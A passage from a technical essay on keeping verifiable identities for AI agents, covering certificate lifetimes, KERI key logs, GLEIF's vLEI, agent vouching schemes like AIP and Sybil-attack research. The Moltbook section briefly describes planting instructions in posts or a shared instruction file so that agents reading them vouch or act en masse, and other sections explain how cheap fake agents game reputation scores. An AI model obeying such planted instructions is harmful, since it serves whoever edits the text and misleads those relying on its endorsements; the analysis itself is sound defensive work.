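These services had also become more centralised than the CAs behind them. *Reliable and Decentralized Certificate Revocation via DNS* (2025) reports that 62% of answers passed through one content delivery company, Akamai. It proposes publishing the serial numbers of revoked certificates in signed DNS records instead.

### Certificates that expire sooner

Revocation fails if a message doesn't arrive, but expiry needs no message because the certificate contains its expiry date and practically all software checks it. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a web certificate from 398 days to 47 in three steps. Twenty-five CAs voted in favour, as did Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, and five CAs abstained.

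| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2026 | Maximum for all CAs falls from 398 to 200 days |
| 10 February 2027 | Let's Encrypt's default falls from 90 to 64 days |
| 15 March 2027 | Maximum for all CAs falls to 100 days |
| 16 February 2028 | Let's Encrypt's default falls to 45 days |
| 15 March 2029 | Maximum for all CAs falls to 47 days |

As of December 2026, only the first of these changes is in force. Clint Wilson of Apple, who wrote the proposal, explained in *Ballot SC-081 Input Requested* (2024) that he chose 47 days because it leaves a small margin above 45. Many websites renew after two thirds of a certificate's lifetime, which for a 45-day certificate is every 30 days.

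Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last 160 hours, just under a week, which became generally available in January 2026 to owners who request them. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, says there is no plan to make them the default because not every owner has fully automated renewal. According to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, the vast majority of its certificates still lasted 90 days in July 2026.

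The argument for the vote in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) was partly about revocation. The Forum's rules already required CAs to revoke some certificates within 24 hours, but CAs did not consistently do so. The argument was also about certificates that become wrong even though nobody has stolen a key. A certificate records what the CA found on the day it checked, and the owner may since have sold the domain or let it lapse. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) followed 675,000 certificates that had outlived their domain names. In about 33,000 of these cases, someone had registered the name again, and some of the old certificates were still in use on servers when the new owner took over.

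The Forum also shortened how long a CA may reuse an earlier check of who controls a domain. If a CA may reuse a check for *U* days and then issue a certificate for *L* days, a former owner could hold a valid certificate for up to *U* + *L* days after the last check. Under the old rules this was 398 + 398 = 796 days. From March 2029 it will be 10 + 47 = 57 days. Let's Encrypt's present default gives 30 + 90 = 120 days, which will fall to 74 in February 2027. It plans to cut the reuse period to seven hours a year later, so the total will be slightly more than the 45-day certificate lifetime.

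### How long a thief can use a stolen key

Suppose someone copies Harbour's private key. The time for which the thief can deceive a particular client depends on four quantities:

- *R*, the time left before the certificate expires.
- *D*, the time until Harbour discovers the theft.
- *A*, the time Harbour and the CA then take to revoke the certificate.
- *V*, the time until the revocation reaches this client and takes effect.

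The client is exposed for whichever is shorter, the remaining lifetime or the three delays together:

exposure = min(*R*, *D* + *A* + *V*)

*D* has no limit if the theft goes unnoticed, and *V* has no limit if the client never checks for revocation. In either case, the exposure ends only when the certificate expires. Suppose Harbour discovers the theft after 10 days and takes one day to have the certificate revoked, and the client learns of the revocation 12 hours later. For the table, assume that the thief copied the key on the certificate's first day.

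| Certificate lifetime | Client receives the revocation | Nobody notices, or the client never checks |
|---|---|---|
| 398 days | 11.5 days | 398 days |
| 90 days | 11.5 days | 90 days |
| 47 days | 11.5 days | 47 days |
| 160 hours | 6.7 days | 6.7 days |
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |

Even if the revocation reached the client at once, the exposure would fall only from 11.5 to 11 days, because Harbour took 10 days to notice. Revocation makes no difference with the 160-hour certificate, because it expires before Harbour notices.

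The worst case is a key stolen on the certificate's first day, when its whole lifetime is left. If the website renews after two thirds of the lifetime, at least one third is always left. If theft is equally likely at any time, the average time left is two thirds of the lifetime, or 60 days for a 90-day certificate and about four and a half days for a 160-hour one.

The calculation assumes that each new certificate has a new key. If Harbour renews with the old key, the thief can use the new certificate too, and each renewal extends the time the stolen key is useful. The calculation also assumes that the thief cannot steal the new key. Heartbleed was exploitable for more than two years before it became public, and anyone who knew about it could have stolen each new key in turn. During that time, 47-day certificates would have forced the thief to steal keys more often but would not have stopped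 the attack. They would have helped after April 2014, when servers had been patched but most owners had not revoked their old certificates.

### An agent that lasts ten minutes and one that lasts ten years

Very short-lived certificates suit agents that exist for a single job. Suppose Harbour's translator starts a helper that needs ten minutes to translate one document. Harbour generates a key for the helper and certifies it for 15 minutes. None of the revocation methods above would reliably reach a client in that time, so Harbour can do without them. *Fine-grained CDN Delegation* (2025) recommends the same approach for website owners who authorise delivery companies to serve their pages, because letting a short permission expire is the simplest way to withdraw it.

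The limit applies only to the helper's own key. Harbour needs another key to sign its helpers' certificates, which has to last longer than the helper's key. Anyone who steals this signing key can certify new helpers until Harbour finds out.

Clocks also matter more. A client whose clock is five minutes slow will accept a 15-minute certificate for a third longer than Harbour intended. Someone who has the old key can still sign a receipt after the certificate expires and backdate it, so a client that wants to keep a receipt from the helper needs separate evidence of when the helper signed it, such as a timestamp from a third party.

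The translator has the opposite problem, because its clients should still recognise it in ten years. By then it will have gone through about 120 certificates if it uses 45-day certificates and renews them every 30 days, or more than 800 if it uses 160-hour certificates. If every certificate has a new key, reviews filed under the first key soon stop matching the translator's current key. Clients have to file reviews under the translator's name instead, or follow a signed link from each key to the next, as some designs without an issuer allow.

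Frequent renewal also makes the translator more dependent on its CA. If it tries to renew a 90-day certificate after 60 days and the CA is unavailable, Harbour has 30 days to find another CA. With a 160-hour certificate, also renewed two-thirds of the way through its life, Harbour has about 53 hours before clients start rejecting an honest agent.

### Which claimant gets the next certificate

About 120 times in ten years, someone has to decide who is entitled to be the translator. Suppose Harbour has moved the translator to a rented server, but the old process is still running by mistake. An employee has also restored a backup on a third machine, and a thief has copied the whole directory. All four copies have the current private key and the password for Harbour's domain settings, and all four request a new certificate.

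A CA such as Let's Encrypt checks only whether an applicant controls the domain. Anyone with the password can prove this, so all four can pass. The CA can then issue each of them a valid certificate for a different key, because it does not check which agent succeeds the old one. The thief no longer needs the stolen key, and the damage can continue after the first certificate expires.

Harbour can prevent this by keeping the means of renewal off the translator, on a separate machine that requests the certificates and hands them out. A thief who has copied only the translator's files then loses access when the current certificate expires. This would be easier with DNS-PERSIST-01, a new way of proving control of a domain, which Let's Encrypt is helping to standardise. Harbour would set up a DNS record once, and the renewal software would not need access to the domain's settings. The software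 would still need the login for Harbour's account with the CA, so Harbour would need to protect that login.

The separate machine then has to make the choice that the CA avoided. It could issue one certificate per period for each old key and raise an alarm if a second request arrives from a holder of the same key. The alarm would show that there are at least two claimants, but not which is genuine. If the thief asked first, the real translator would be locked out. Harbour has to decide which claimant is genuine from its own records of where it installed the translator.

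Refusing to renew the old process's certificate could take up to 45 days to shut it out. Services that can't wait need a quicker method, such as fencing, in which they refuse an instance once Harbour has authorised a newer one. Short certificate lifetimes work better against old backups. A backup made more than 45 days ago contains only an expired certificate, so the restored agent has to apply for a new one before clients will accept it, which gives Harbour a chance to notice the restoration.

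Changing hosting companies raises a similar problem. A company that manages its customers' certificates also holds the private keys, so it can still present a valid certificate for Harbour's website after Harbour leaves. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) notes that owners in this position usually cannot revoke the certificate directly, and that revoking it may affect other websites that share it. In practice, Harbour waits for the certificate to expire.

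The owner of a PGP key can make a revocation certificate without asking anyone, and can otherwise keep using the key for as long as introducers' signatures remain valid. An agent with 45-day certificates needs a CA to agree to renew them every month. If one CA refuses, Harbour can apply to another, but that CA will also check whether Harbour controls the domain name.

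## KERI: key histories that need no issuer

An agent could do without a CA by announcing each new key in a message signed with the old one, but a thief who had copied the old key could sign such a message too. To prevent this, Smith (2019) proposed in *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI) Design* that owners commit to their next key in advance and keep it hidden until they need it. KERI is the most complete attempt so far to keep one identity across many keys without an issuer.

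Smith argues that people only rent their domain names. They need an administrator's continuing permission to keep a name and any reputation they build under it. The current specification, Trust Over IP's *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)* (2026), adds that a new certificate has no cryptographic link to the old key, so replacing a key amounts to starting over. It suggests this may be a main reason PGP's web of trust failed, although the work of rating introducers also put people off.

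### An identifier made from its first key

A self-certifying identifier is computed from a public key, so nobody has to assign it. In the simplest kind, the public key itself is the identifier. Anyone who has the identifier can check its owner's signatures, but the owner has to abandon the identifier if someone steals the private key.

KERI usually uses the hash of the first entry in the owner's log as the identifier. That entry has to contain the identifier, so the software fills the space with placeholder characters, computes the hash and then replaces the placeholders with the result. If anyone changes the entry, its hash no longer matches the identifier.

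If Harbour's translator has an identifier of this kind, it can sign a random number to prove to a buyer that it controls the identifier. As with a bare public key, someone the buyer already trusts still has to connect the identifier with Harbour.

### A log with three events

The translator's log starts with an inception event, which creates the identifier. A rotation event replaces the key. An interaction event records the hash of a document, such as a contract, without changing the key. In the table, pk0 is the first public key, sk0 is its private key, and H is the hash function.

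| Event | Current public key | Commitment to the next key | Other contents | Signed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: inception | pk0 | H(pk1) | Names of four witnesses | sk0 |
| 1: interaction | pk0 | H(pk1), unchanged | H(contract), H(event 0) | sk0 |
| 2: rotation | pk1 | H(pk2) | H(event 1) | sk1 |

Harbour generates the first two key pairs before it publishes event 0, but reveals only the hash of pk1. At event 2 it reveals pk1 and commits to a third key. A buyer who receives the log makes these checks:

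1. The hash of event 0 matches the translator's identifier.
2. pk0 verifies the signatures on events 0 and 1.
3. Events 1 and 2 each contain the hash of the event before.
4. The hash of pk1 matches the commitment in event 0, and pk1 verifies the signature on event 2.

The buyer can then accept pk1 as the current key and reject new messages signed with sk0. The buyer can still verify the contract from event 1, because its place in the log shows that the translator recorded it before retiring sk0.

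The buyer can download the log from any server, since an altered event would fail one of these checks. But a dishonest server can leave out the latest events. A buyer who receives only events 0 and 1 will still accept the retired key, just as a browser accepts a revoked certificate if it hasn't received the revocation.

### Witnesses and watchers

Harbour's four witnesses are servers that store the log and provide it when the translator is offline. Each witness checks every new event, signs a receipt for the first valid version it receives and normally rejects any other version. Harbour sets how many receipts an event needs.

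Suppose there are *N* witnesses, an event needs *M* receipts, and up to *F* dishonest witnesses will sign two versions of the same event. Two complete versions need 2*M* receipts between them. Honest witnesses sign once and dishonest ones can sign twice, so they can supply at most *N* + *F* receipts. Two versions therefore cannot both succeed if

2*M* > *N* + *F*

With four witnesses, one of them dishonest, a threshold of three is enough, because two versions would need six receipts and only five are possible. The translator can still add events if one witness is out of service.

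But Harbour chooses the witnesses and could conspire with them. Buyers can protect themselves with watchers, which are servers they choose that keep copies of many owners' logs. A watcher also keeps the first version it sees of an event. Buyers don't have to reveal which watchers they use, so an attacker may not know which ones to deceive.

### A thief with the current key

Suppose a thief copies sk1 from the translator's server after event 2, while Harbour keeps sk2 on an offline machine. The thief can sign messages as the translator. He can also write an interaction event at position 3 if the witnesses give receipts for any event with a valid signature. Witnesses can make writing that event harder by requiring a separate login from Harbour.

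The thief cannot write a valid rotation at position 3, because it would have to reveal a public key whose hash is H(pk2) and carry a signature made with sk2, and he has neither key. Even a quantum computer that could calculate private keys from public ones could not calculate sk2, because Harbour has published only a hash of pk2.

Once Harbour discovers the theft, it publishes its own event 3, a rotation to pk2. Under KERI's rules, a rotation replaces an interaction event at the same position and everything the thief added after it. Anyone who has already seen the thief's events keeps them on a disputed branch in their copy. Trust Over IP still holds owners responsible for harm from a stolen key, so a buyer who relied on a forged contract may have a claim against Harbour.

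The thief can also try to rewrite event 2. He now has sk1, the key that signed it, so he can sign another version that commits to his own key and appoints his own witnesses. Anyone who has seen the original will reject the forgery, because one ordinary rotation cannot replace another. But a newcomer who receives only the forgery will find that every check succeeds.

Harbour can reduce this risk by never using a rotation key for everyday work. Event 2 would reveal pk1 to satisfy the earlier commitment. It would also introduce a new signing key and give pk1 no further signing authority. Harbour would use sk1 once, on the offline machine, and the translator's server would never have it.

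### A thief with the next key

If the thief also steals sk2, he can publish a valid event 3 that commits to a next key he controls and replaces the witnesses with his own. If most buyers and watchers see this version first, Harbour's own rotation will look like the forgery. Trust Over IP concedes that such a theft may "effectively and irreversibly capture control" of the identifier.

KERI offers two main defences:

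- Harbour can commit to several next keys and require signatures from some of them. With three keys of weight one half, any two can authorise a rotation. Harbour could also leave two reserve keys of weight one quarter with escrow companies. If only one of the three main keys is available, it can authorise a rotation together with both reserve keys.
- Harbour can create the translator's identifier as a delegate of its main identifier. Every rotation by the translator then needs an approval in Harbour's own log, so the thief also has to deceive Harbour or steal its signing key. If Harbour approves a false rotation, it can still help the translator replace it, but not after approving a second one that builds on the first.

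### What to do about conflicting histories

Trust Over IP uses "duplicity" for two valid versions of the same event. To detect it, a buyer must compare both versions, for example by checking the current log against an old copy it saved or by asking a watcher that has a different version. A buyer that meets the translator for the first time and asks only one server sees a single consistent history. The same can happen when a certificate log shows different versions to different readers.

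The right response depends on the events in conflict:

| Conflict at one position | What the buyer should do |
|---|---|
| An interaction and a rotation | Follow the rotation, unless another rotation already comes later in the log |
| Two interactions | Stop relying on the identifier until a rotation settles the dispute |
| Two rotations of an ordinary identifier | Treat the dispute as unresolvable from the log |

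In the last case, Trust Over IP lets buyers either abandon the identifier or keep relying on the version they saw first. Keeping the first version makes sense if the other appeared years later, probably after someone stole an old key. A newcomer who receives both at once can't tell from the log which came first, and needs evidence from someone who saw the original before the other appeared. A thief with an old key can therefore make newcomers doubt the identifier without taking it over.

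### A copied agent

Suppose Harbour duplicates the translator's whole directory after event 2, and this time the directory contains both sk1 and sk2. Copies A and B can each write event 3. If A records an exclusive contract with one publisher and B records an exclusive contract with a different publisher, event 3 has two versions, both signed with sk1.

At most one version can collect three receipts if no more than one witness is dishonest. If two witnesses see A's version first and the other two see B's, neither version gets enough. Anyone who obtains both versions has proof that something is wrong but can't tell from the log which copy is the original. Three receipts for A's version would show only that it reached the witnesses sooner.

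The copies may never conflict. If B downloads the latest log before acting, it finds A's event 3 and can add event 4, so the log looks like the work of a single agent. The copies can also sign ordinary messages without adding anything to the log. A publisher that wants an exclusive contract should therefore insist that the translator record it in the log, and check the rest of the log for earlier commitments.

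A can try to shut B out by rotating, but B also has sk2, the next signing key, so B can still sign until A rotates again to a key it generated after the copying. A can instead shut B out in one rotation by adding a fresh signing key and giving pk2 no signing authority. Neither method works if the translator calculates all its private keys from one secret seed, which Trust Over IP permits to save storage, because B also has the seed and can calculate each new key. B can also use any of these methods against A.

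Harbour can avoid this contest by keeping the rotation keys off the translator's server. Neither copy could then rotate the signing key, and Harbour would choose from its own records which copy should receive the next one. KERI supports this arrangement for owners who let a hosting company sign on their behalf but want to be able to dismiss it.

Harbour can create a separate delegated identifier for each spawned agent or deliberate copy. The first event in each new log records Harbour's identifier as the delegator. Buyers can then see that the agents belong to the same owner without confusing their histories.

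### A reset agent

Suppose Harbour made a backup on Monday, when the log ended at event 1, and the translator rotated its key in event 2 on Wednesday. After a fault on Thursday, Harbour restores the backup, which contains sk0 and sk1. If the translator signs with sk0, buyers who have event 2 will reject the signature. If it tries to rotate, it will produce a second version of event 2. Buyers cannot distinguish this honest mistake from theft.

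The restored translator should therefore download its latest log from the witnesses before it signs anything. It would then find event 2 and could continue with sk1. But the translator generated sk2 on Wednesday, after the backup, so unless Harbour has another copy, the translator can never rotate again. If there had been two rotations since Monday, it might not even have the current signing key. Backing up a secret seed would prevent this, but anyone who copied the backup could calculate every later key.

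The log exposes a reset only if it has gained events since the backup. If the translator had neither rotated its keys nor recorded a document since Monday, its old log would still be complete, and buyers would have no sign that it had forgotten Tuesday's job. If it had recorded the job, the restored translator would find an unfamiliar hash in its log and could ask clients for the matching document. Hardware counters that cannot run backwards can also reveal a reset.

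### GLEIF and the return of the issuer

The most prominent organisation to adopt KERI is the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which runs a worldwide system of identification codes for companies, called Legal Entity Identifiers (LEIs). The G20 and the Financial Stability Board introduced LEIs after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators had struggled to work out which firms were exposed to one another. GLEIF's verifiable LEI (vLEI) is a credential that links a company's LEI to its KERI identifier.

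If Harbour obtained a vLEI, a buyer could check who is behind its identifier. GLEIF qualifies other organisations to issue vLEIs to companies, which can also obtain credentials for people who act on their behalf. GLEIF checks the issuers' representatives in live sessions, and its *Qualified vLEI Issuer Identifier Governance Framework and vLEI Credential Framework* (2025) forbids video filters and avatars in these sessions.

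This brings back a central trust anchor. GLEIF (2022) describes its root identifier as the root of trust for the whole system. The issuers' identifiers are delegated from GLEIF's, so under KERI's rules the issuers can't change their keys without GLEIF's approval. But Harbour would depend on GLEIF less than a website depends on its CA. If an issuer withdrew Harbour's credential, Harbour would lose its certified name but keep its identifier, its log and any reviews clients had filed under that identifier.

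*Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a GLEIF working paper that does not represent GLEIF's official position, discusses extending the system to AI agents with an "Agent Mandate Credential". An agent could use this credential to prove which organisation it represents and what that organisation has authorised it to do. For example, Harbour's translator could show a buyer that it may accept jobs for Harbour, perhaps up to a certain value.

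According to the paper, agents will work in groups, often briefly and on narrow tasks. Companies would need to issue and revoke the agents' credentials frequently, perhaps during a job. The paper warns that this may be difficult in systems where an outside party has to approve every new credential. Harbour would therefore benefit from being able to issue mandates itself, with its vLEI linking them to a recognised company.

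So far the evidence for agents consists of demonstrations. *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity* (Kech, 2026) describes Agent-Anchor, a prototype that let customers check during a call or chat whether an agent came from the company it named. The prototype was a runner-up in one category of a GLEIF competition with more than 110 entries. Kech, GLEIF's chief executive, notes that methods for identifying the AI model behind an agent are not yet in production, and argues that companies should establish organisational identity now.

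A mandate can show who is responsible for an agent but not how many copies are running, because a copy that has the agent's keys can present the same mandate. Knowing who is responsible may be enough for a routine payment but not for an exclusive contract.

### Complexity, adoption and recovery

KERI is hard to implement. The specification is 185 pages long and uses its own data encoding. Besides witnesses and watchers, it defines "jurors", which collect evidence of conflicting histories, and "judges", which evaluate that evidence. A small firm would need to understand these roles or pay someone else to run them.

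Smith replies that KERI can be much faster than a shared ledger and can scale more easily. A payment ledger has to order everyone's transactions so that nobody spends the same money twice. A key history needs only the order of one owner's events, which the owner already determines. With four witnesses, distributing all the receipts for an event takes at most eight exchanges. Two parties that deal directly can exchange their logs and do without witnesses. KERI therefore needs fewer resources to run, but someone still has to write and check the software.

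Adoption is also limited. LF Decentralized Trust says in a presentation that KERI "bounced around the ecosystem" before it moved to Trust Over IP, the standards group that now publishes it. *The Know-Your-Business Business* (Birch, 2026) puts the number of ordinary LEIs at just over three million, while one commercial database tracks more than 625 million businesses. Fewer than one business in 200 therefore has the code that a vLEI builds on. Birch explains that most holders have an LEI because regulation requires it.

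There are signs of growing interest in GLEIF's vLEI. GLEIF has tested it with the Bank for International Settlements as a way to spare businesses repeated identity checks abroad, according to Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance*. Asset Servicing Times' *GLEIF qualifies TrustAsia as vLEI Issuer* reports that GLEIF has also qualified TrustAsia as an issuer, and that TrustAsia plans to explore using the vLEI with signed PDFs. But low adoption also weakens KERI's security, because newcomers need watchers that saw the original events to protect them from histories forged with old keys. Trust Over IP describes a global network of watchers as something KERI will eventually produce.

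The most serious objection to KERI is that an owner who loses the next key, or whose next key a thief uses first, has nobody to appeal to unless they arranged a safeguard beforehand. GLEIF's *Expanding vLEI Ecosystem* (2025) lists key recovery among KERI's advantages, and KERI does let an owner recover from the theft of a current signing key.

GLEIF's *verifiable LEI (vLEI) Ecosystem Governance Framework v4.0 Glossary* (2026) requires GLEIF to have a policy for keeping control of its root identifier, which also covers people or organisations that hold keys in escrow. It only recommends such a policy for issuers and companies. A CA can help a customer who has lost every key by checking the customer's claim to the name and issuing a new certificate. The same power lets a careless or compromised CA give the name to an impostor, and KERI's designers chose to do without it.

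## Agents vouching for agents when new identities cost nothing

Anyone can create a KERI identifier for free, and its log records which keys control it but not whether their holder is trustworthy. Several 2026 projects try to establish that trust by letting AI agents vouch for one another, much as PGP users sign each other's keys. But one person can start a thousand agents and have them all vouch for one another, which is far easier than getting a thousand people to sign keys in person.

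### How the Agent Identity Protocol works

The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) is a small open-source project built by a person who signs as hauspost and an AI agent called The Nexus Guard. Several unrelated designs share the name, including the one in Fane's *OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (2026).

Suppose Harbour's translator joins AIP. It generates a key pair and hashes the public key, and the first 16 bytes of the hash become its DID. A printer's agent that has worked with the translator can then sign a vouch, which contains the translator's DID, a scope and an expiry date. The scope can be general trust, trust in the translator's code or trust in the translator as a correspondent. A vouch lasts 90 days by default, but the printer's agent can withdraw it sooner.

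According to AIP's own account, an agent's trust score depends on how many vouches it has, how trusted the vouchers are and how old the vouches are. A client can also ask for a score based on the chain of vouches that leads from itself to a stranger. AIP's documentation multiplies this score by 0.8 for each step:

score = 0.8^*h*

Here *h* is the number of steps, so a stranger two steps away scores 0.64. In one of the documentation's examples, software accepts any agent that scores above 0.3, so it would accept an agent five steps away (0.33) but not one six steps away (0.26).

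A single server, run by the project, stores AIP's DIDs and vouches in one database file and calculates the scores, although the project advertises AIP as needing no central registry. A client that relies on a score therefore trusts this server to count every vouch and withdrawal. Agents keep their own keys, and anyone can check the signature on a vouch offline, but a client that checks a saved vouch this way may not learn of a withdrawal until the vouch expires, up to 90 days later.

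AIP also gives a "Verified" badge to agents with at least three vouches for their code. The published rule does not specify who must make these vouches. Taken literally, it would let an operator create four agents and have three of them vouch for the fourth. This is well within the server's limits of ten registrations an hour from one internet address and 20 vouches an hour from one agent.

The chain score is harder to fake because the chain has to start with the client. But if an attacker, Mallory, gets one genuine vouch from an agent the client trusts, she can attach any number of her own agents behind it. Each agent's score depends on the length of its chain, so the thousandth agent attached at the same point scores as well as the first.

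Very few agents use AIP. The Nexus Guard counted 11 on 20 February 2026 (*How AI Agents Build Trust*). By 11 March there were 14, with 18 vouches between them (*We Built a Live Trust Observatory for Our AI Agent Network*), and a later post mentions 22 (*VentureBeat Just Mapped Four Identity Gaps*). The software package directory depscope lists 23 downloads a week.

The project reports that a February security audit found four critical vulnerabilities, all fixed within a day, but its summary does not name the auditor. An automated scan in ClawHub's *Aip Identity* warned that an unencrypted private key on the user's computer controls the agent's identity and vouches. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of how AIP handles false vouches. The project concedes that vouches make Sybil attacks harder but do not eliminate them.

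### Douceur's result

The problem is much older than AI agents. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, asked how a computer can tell whether two identities on a network belong to two different parties. If no trusted authority vouches for them, the only direct evidence is that they can do something together that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same moment. He proved four limits on this approach:

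- An attacker with 50 times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass for 50 members.
- If the tests are not simultaneous, an attacker can pass them one after another with the same computer, so there is no limit on the number of false identities.
- Suppose members accept any newcomer for whom *q* accepted identities vouch. An attacker who gets *q* false identities accepted can use them to vouch for as many more as she likes.
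- If honest members run their tests at different times, even the weakest attacker can present one identity for every *q* honest members. With 1,000 honest members and *q* = 10, that makes 100 identities.

A network could avoid these problems if all its members had nearly equal resources, everyone tested everyone else at the same time, and a newcomer needed more parties to vouch for it than there were dishonest parties. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for a large network.

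He also points out that some systems implicitly rely on an authority. A limit on registrations per internet address, like AIP's, works only while addresses are scarce, which depends on the organisations that allocate them. Attackers can also take over other people's addresses.

Douceur's result applies when a program has to judge strangers from messages alone, as most agents must. His model leaves out direct physical links, so the result does not rule out a web of trust between people who know each other, such as two developers who meet and compare passports.

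### Counting links instead of agents

An attacker can create agents for free but cannot forge honest agents' vouches for them. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) bases its defence for peer-to-peer networks on this difference. It represents the network as a graph in which each link joins two people who trust each other in real life. The attacker's false identities lie in one region of the graph and the honest members in another. The only links between the regions, called attack edges, come from honest people whom the attacker has deceived.

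If she has ten such links and a million false identities, cutting just ten links would separate a million members from everyone else. Real social networks rarely have such narrow bottlenecks. SybilGuard uses the bottleneck to limit her without having to find it:

1. Each member fixes a rule that pairs every incoming link with an outgoing one. A route follows these rules from member to member for *w* steps.
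2. Each member registers its public key with everyone along its own routes.
3. A verifier accepts a stranger if their routes cross and the member at the crossing confirms that the stranger registered there. In the full version, at least half of the verifier's routes have to accept the stranger.

Two routes that cross the same link in the same direction follow the same path from then on. All of Mallory's routes that enter through one link therefore merge into a single path. The members along that path have room for only *w* registrations from that link, so only about *w* of her identities can register through each link, however many she creates.

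In a simulated network of a million honest members, *w* was about 2,000. *SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, reduced the number of false identities accepted per link to about 10 by using many short routes instead of a few long ones. The table applies these figures to Mallory's attack on a million honest agents.

| Links from honest agents to Mallory's | False agents accepted under SybilGuard | False agents accepted under SybilLimit |
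|---|---|---|
| 50 | About 100,000 | About 500 |
| 500 | About 1,000,000 | About 5,000 |
| 50,000 | No limit | About 500,000 |

With 50 links, Mallory's agents would make up 9% of all accepted agents under SybilGuard but only 0.05% under SybilLimit. SybilGuard's guarantee ends at about 15,000 links and SybilLimit's at about 100,000. The SybilLimit paper also proves that no method of this kind can reduce the number of Mallory's agents accepted per link to zero.

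The limits depend on several assumptions about the network:

- A link takes real effort to win. SybilGuard's designers had colleagues and relatives in mind, who would exchange a secret key by phone or in person.
- Mallory gets only one link from each person she deceives, however many identities she has.
- Each honest person has one identity.
- The honest region has no bottlenecks of its own, so a random walk through it soon has a similar chance of ending on any link.

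The last assumption was controversial, because people form close-knit groups with few links between them. The SybilLimit paper tested it on data from two social networking sites and a database of co-authors, the largest with nearly a million members. Random walks mixed well within 10 to 20 steps. These were networks of people, and nobody has shown that networks of agents have the same structure.

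### When programs do the vouching

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular in January 2026, showed how easy it can be to create agent identities. The security company Wiz found a misconfigured database there and reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that the site had 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. Anyone could have registered millions more with a simple loop.

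A few people may have registered most of the agents, so the average of 88 per owner may not be typical. Many registered agents also did little. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found posts from only about 121,000 agents over 40 days.

Even the number of owners may be too high, because Moltbook identified owners by their X accounts, and one person can have several. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) counted 18,651 owner accounts, of which 31% had no followers and may have existed only to register agents. Of 22,020 agents seen early on, 31% belonged to groups with nearly identical names, such as 167 agents called "coalition_node".

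Agents also endorse others more readily than people do. Moltbook's agents fetched an instruction file from the site every 30 minutes. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored general advice to upvote good posts until the site made upvoting an explicit step in this file. Whoever controls such a file could make thousands of agents with honest owners vouch for a stranger at once. Wiz showed that outsiders could edit any post on Moltbook, which would have let them plant instructions for the agents that read the post.

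Automatic vouching undermines the assumption that links to honest agents take effort to get. If 5% of a million honest agents automatically vouched for any agent that completed a small job for them, an attacker could collect 50,000 links. Under SybilLimit, the attacker's agents would then make up a third of all accepted agents. The attacker could also get several links from the same honest agent by using different identities, because the honest agent cannot tell that one party runs them all.

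The assumption that each honest party has one identity fails too. Suppose Harbour runs 1,000 honest agents that mostly vouch for one another, and only three outsiders have vouched for any of them. Their graph looks the same as an attack with three links to outsiders, so SybilLimit would accept only about 30 of the agents.

The largest body of evidence about agents' reputations comes from ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on blockchains and recording clients' ratings of them. It bars owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can easily open another account. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined more than 170,000 agents on three blockchains up to May 2026:

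| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left without them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of manipulating a score | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The researchers flagged reviewers largely because the same source had first funded their accounts. Some may have been honest customers of the same service, so the true share of false reviewers could be lower. The costs do not depend on how reviewers were flagged. A single top rating was enough to lift the typical rated agent's score above 90.

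PGP users have more protection because they choose their introducers by hand, so an attacker has to deceive someone the user considers careful. AIP treats vouching for an agent as also trusting that agent to vouch for others, two judgements that PGP keeps separate. In one of AIP's examples, Alice vouches for Bob in general and Bob vouches for Carol's code, which gives Alice a trust path to Carol. Bob is then acting as Alice's introducer, although she never considered how carefully he vouches for others.

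A publisher could apply PGP's rule to its agent by naming ten introducers and having the agent check their signatures. Most PGP users never did even that much. If the publisher let the agent choose the introducers, anyone who could influence the agent's instructions could influence the choice.

### Making false identities expensive

Marketplaces could require a deposit from every agent. At $100 each, a thousand false agents would tie up $100,000. The marketplace would have to hold each deposit for as long as the agent was active. Otherwise Mallory could reuse the same $100, just as she can reuse a computer when Douceur's tests are not simultaneous. A deposit also favours rich operators over honest ones. Harbour would have to deposit as much as Mallory to run a thousand agents, and Mallory would get her money back for every agent that nobody caught.

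Another approach is to count only vouches backed by a costly history. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) rate sellers by following past payments outward from the sellers a buyer already uses. They tested this on 66 million payments between agents, worth $6.1 million in total, by simulating attacks on the ratings seen by 813 buyers. Manipulating the ratings cost 20% of those buyers' total spending and was about 23 times as hard as under a standard method that looks for buyers with similar habits.

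A history shows only past behaviour. The SybilGuard paper warns that false identities can behave well at first and then do damage that outweighs it. Newcomers have no history, but a dishonest one may be able to buy an identity that has one, because ERC-8004 identities are tokens that their owners can sell.

AIP now multiplies an agent's vouch score by a measure of its past reliability. The Nexus Guard argues in *Your AI Agent's Vouches Mean Nothing Without Behavioral Proof* that this resists Sybil attacks because nobody can build a reliable record quickly. AIP treats a record as provisional for its first 14 days, but an attacker who plans ahead can build records for a thousand agents during the same 14 days, so the delay is hardly a limit. The developers tried the measure on 13 agents for 28 days, which could not test it against a large attack.

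*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits the money at risk instead of the number of agents. Each link in the network has a capacity in dollars, and a payment goes through only if the links between buyer and seller have enough unused capacity. A good review frees the capacity for later payments, and a bad one destroys it. If honest agents have extended a total of $20 of capacity to Mallory's agents, they can never have more than $20 at risk with her, whether she has four agents or 10,000.

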